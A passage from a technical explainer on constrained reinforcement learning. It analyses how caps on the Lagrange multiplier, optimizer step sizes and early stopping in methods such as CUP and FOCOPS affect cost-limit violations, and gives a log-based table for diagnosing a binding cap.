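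Tetteh and Fleming attribute the negligible effect partly to Adam. The length of Adam's first step does not depend on the size of the excess, so a small extra term changes that step only if it reverses the sign. In the logs, two runs began with costs 45.45 and 150.40 above the limit, and λ moved from 0.001 to 0.036 in both. In later rounds, λ never changed by more than 0.046 at a step size of 0.035, so the limit on how fast λ can move held in training.

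The more important reason is the term's small size, which would have made the danger signal negligible with either optimizer. The term never exceeded 0.0049 over 8,572 rounds of training, while the cost typically differed from the limit by 15.2. With plain gradient descent at the same step size, the term would have added at most about 0.009 to λ over 50 rounds, while a cost 15.2 above the limit would have added 0.53 in a single round.

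These runs also show that an agent can stay over the cost limit even when the multiplier is uncapped. On a race track with many barriers, one version of the method finished with an average λ of 1.26 and an average cost of 40.2, against a limit of 25. The runs lasted one million steps and included only 50 updates of λ, so even a steady violation would have raised λ to only about 1.75. A longer run might have raised λ enough to meet the limit.

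Tetteh and Fleming trained FOCOPS and CUP on the same track with λ capped at 2. The average costs were 27.6 and 33.0 on that track, and 45.1 and 46.9 on another version of it. The cap probably didn't affect these results, because λ started at 0 and would have needed 58 updates at Adam's usual speed to reach 2, but the runs had only 50.

However, the race track is a poor test of the trade-off between reward and safety. None of the policies that Tetteh and Fleming tested for progress completed any of the route's seven stages. The methods with lower average costs also mostly covered less distance, so a lower cost on this track may only mean that the car moved less.

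### Signs of a binding cap

Several causes can produce the same final cost but look different in the logs. The clearest sign of a binding cap is that λ stays at its maximum while the average episode cost stays above d. OmniSafe's CUP logs λ and the number of passes in the second stage, so a user can check for both a binding cap and early stopping.

| λ | Episode cost | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
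| Flat at the cap | Stays above d | The cap is too low, the limit is unattainable, or training has failed |
| Reaches the cap, then falls | Falls to d or below | The cap was high enough for the final policy |
| Still rising at the end | Stays above d | The run was too short or λ moved too slowly |
| Swings up and down | Swings around d | The multiplier updates are unstable |
| Flat at CUP's cap, with few second-stage passes | Stays above d | The cap, early stopping, or both |

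In the first case, a second run with a higher cap can help identify the cause, as in the cap-doubling rule of Chow and colleagues. For CUP, that run should keep the same early-stopping rule, and a third run could relax that rule while keeping the original cap.

An easier first step is to replay λ from the logs of an uncapped run. A user can recompute λ from the recorded costs with a proposed cap and count the rounds in which the cap would have limited λ. The replay keeps the recorded costs fixed, so it cannot show how the agent would have behaved under the weaker penalty. But if λ never reaches the proposed cap, the cap would not have changed the run.

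These checks need the logs of individual runs. If λ is stuck at a cap of 2 in two runs and settles at 0.5 in a third, the average is 1.5, and the cap would seem never to have mattered in a plot of the average. The average cost can hide the problem too. Costs of 35, 35 and 5 average 25, which is the limit, although two of the three agents exceed it.
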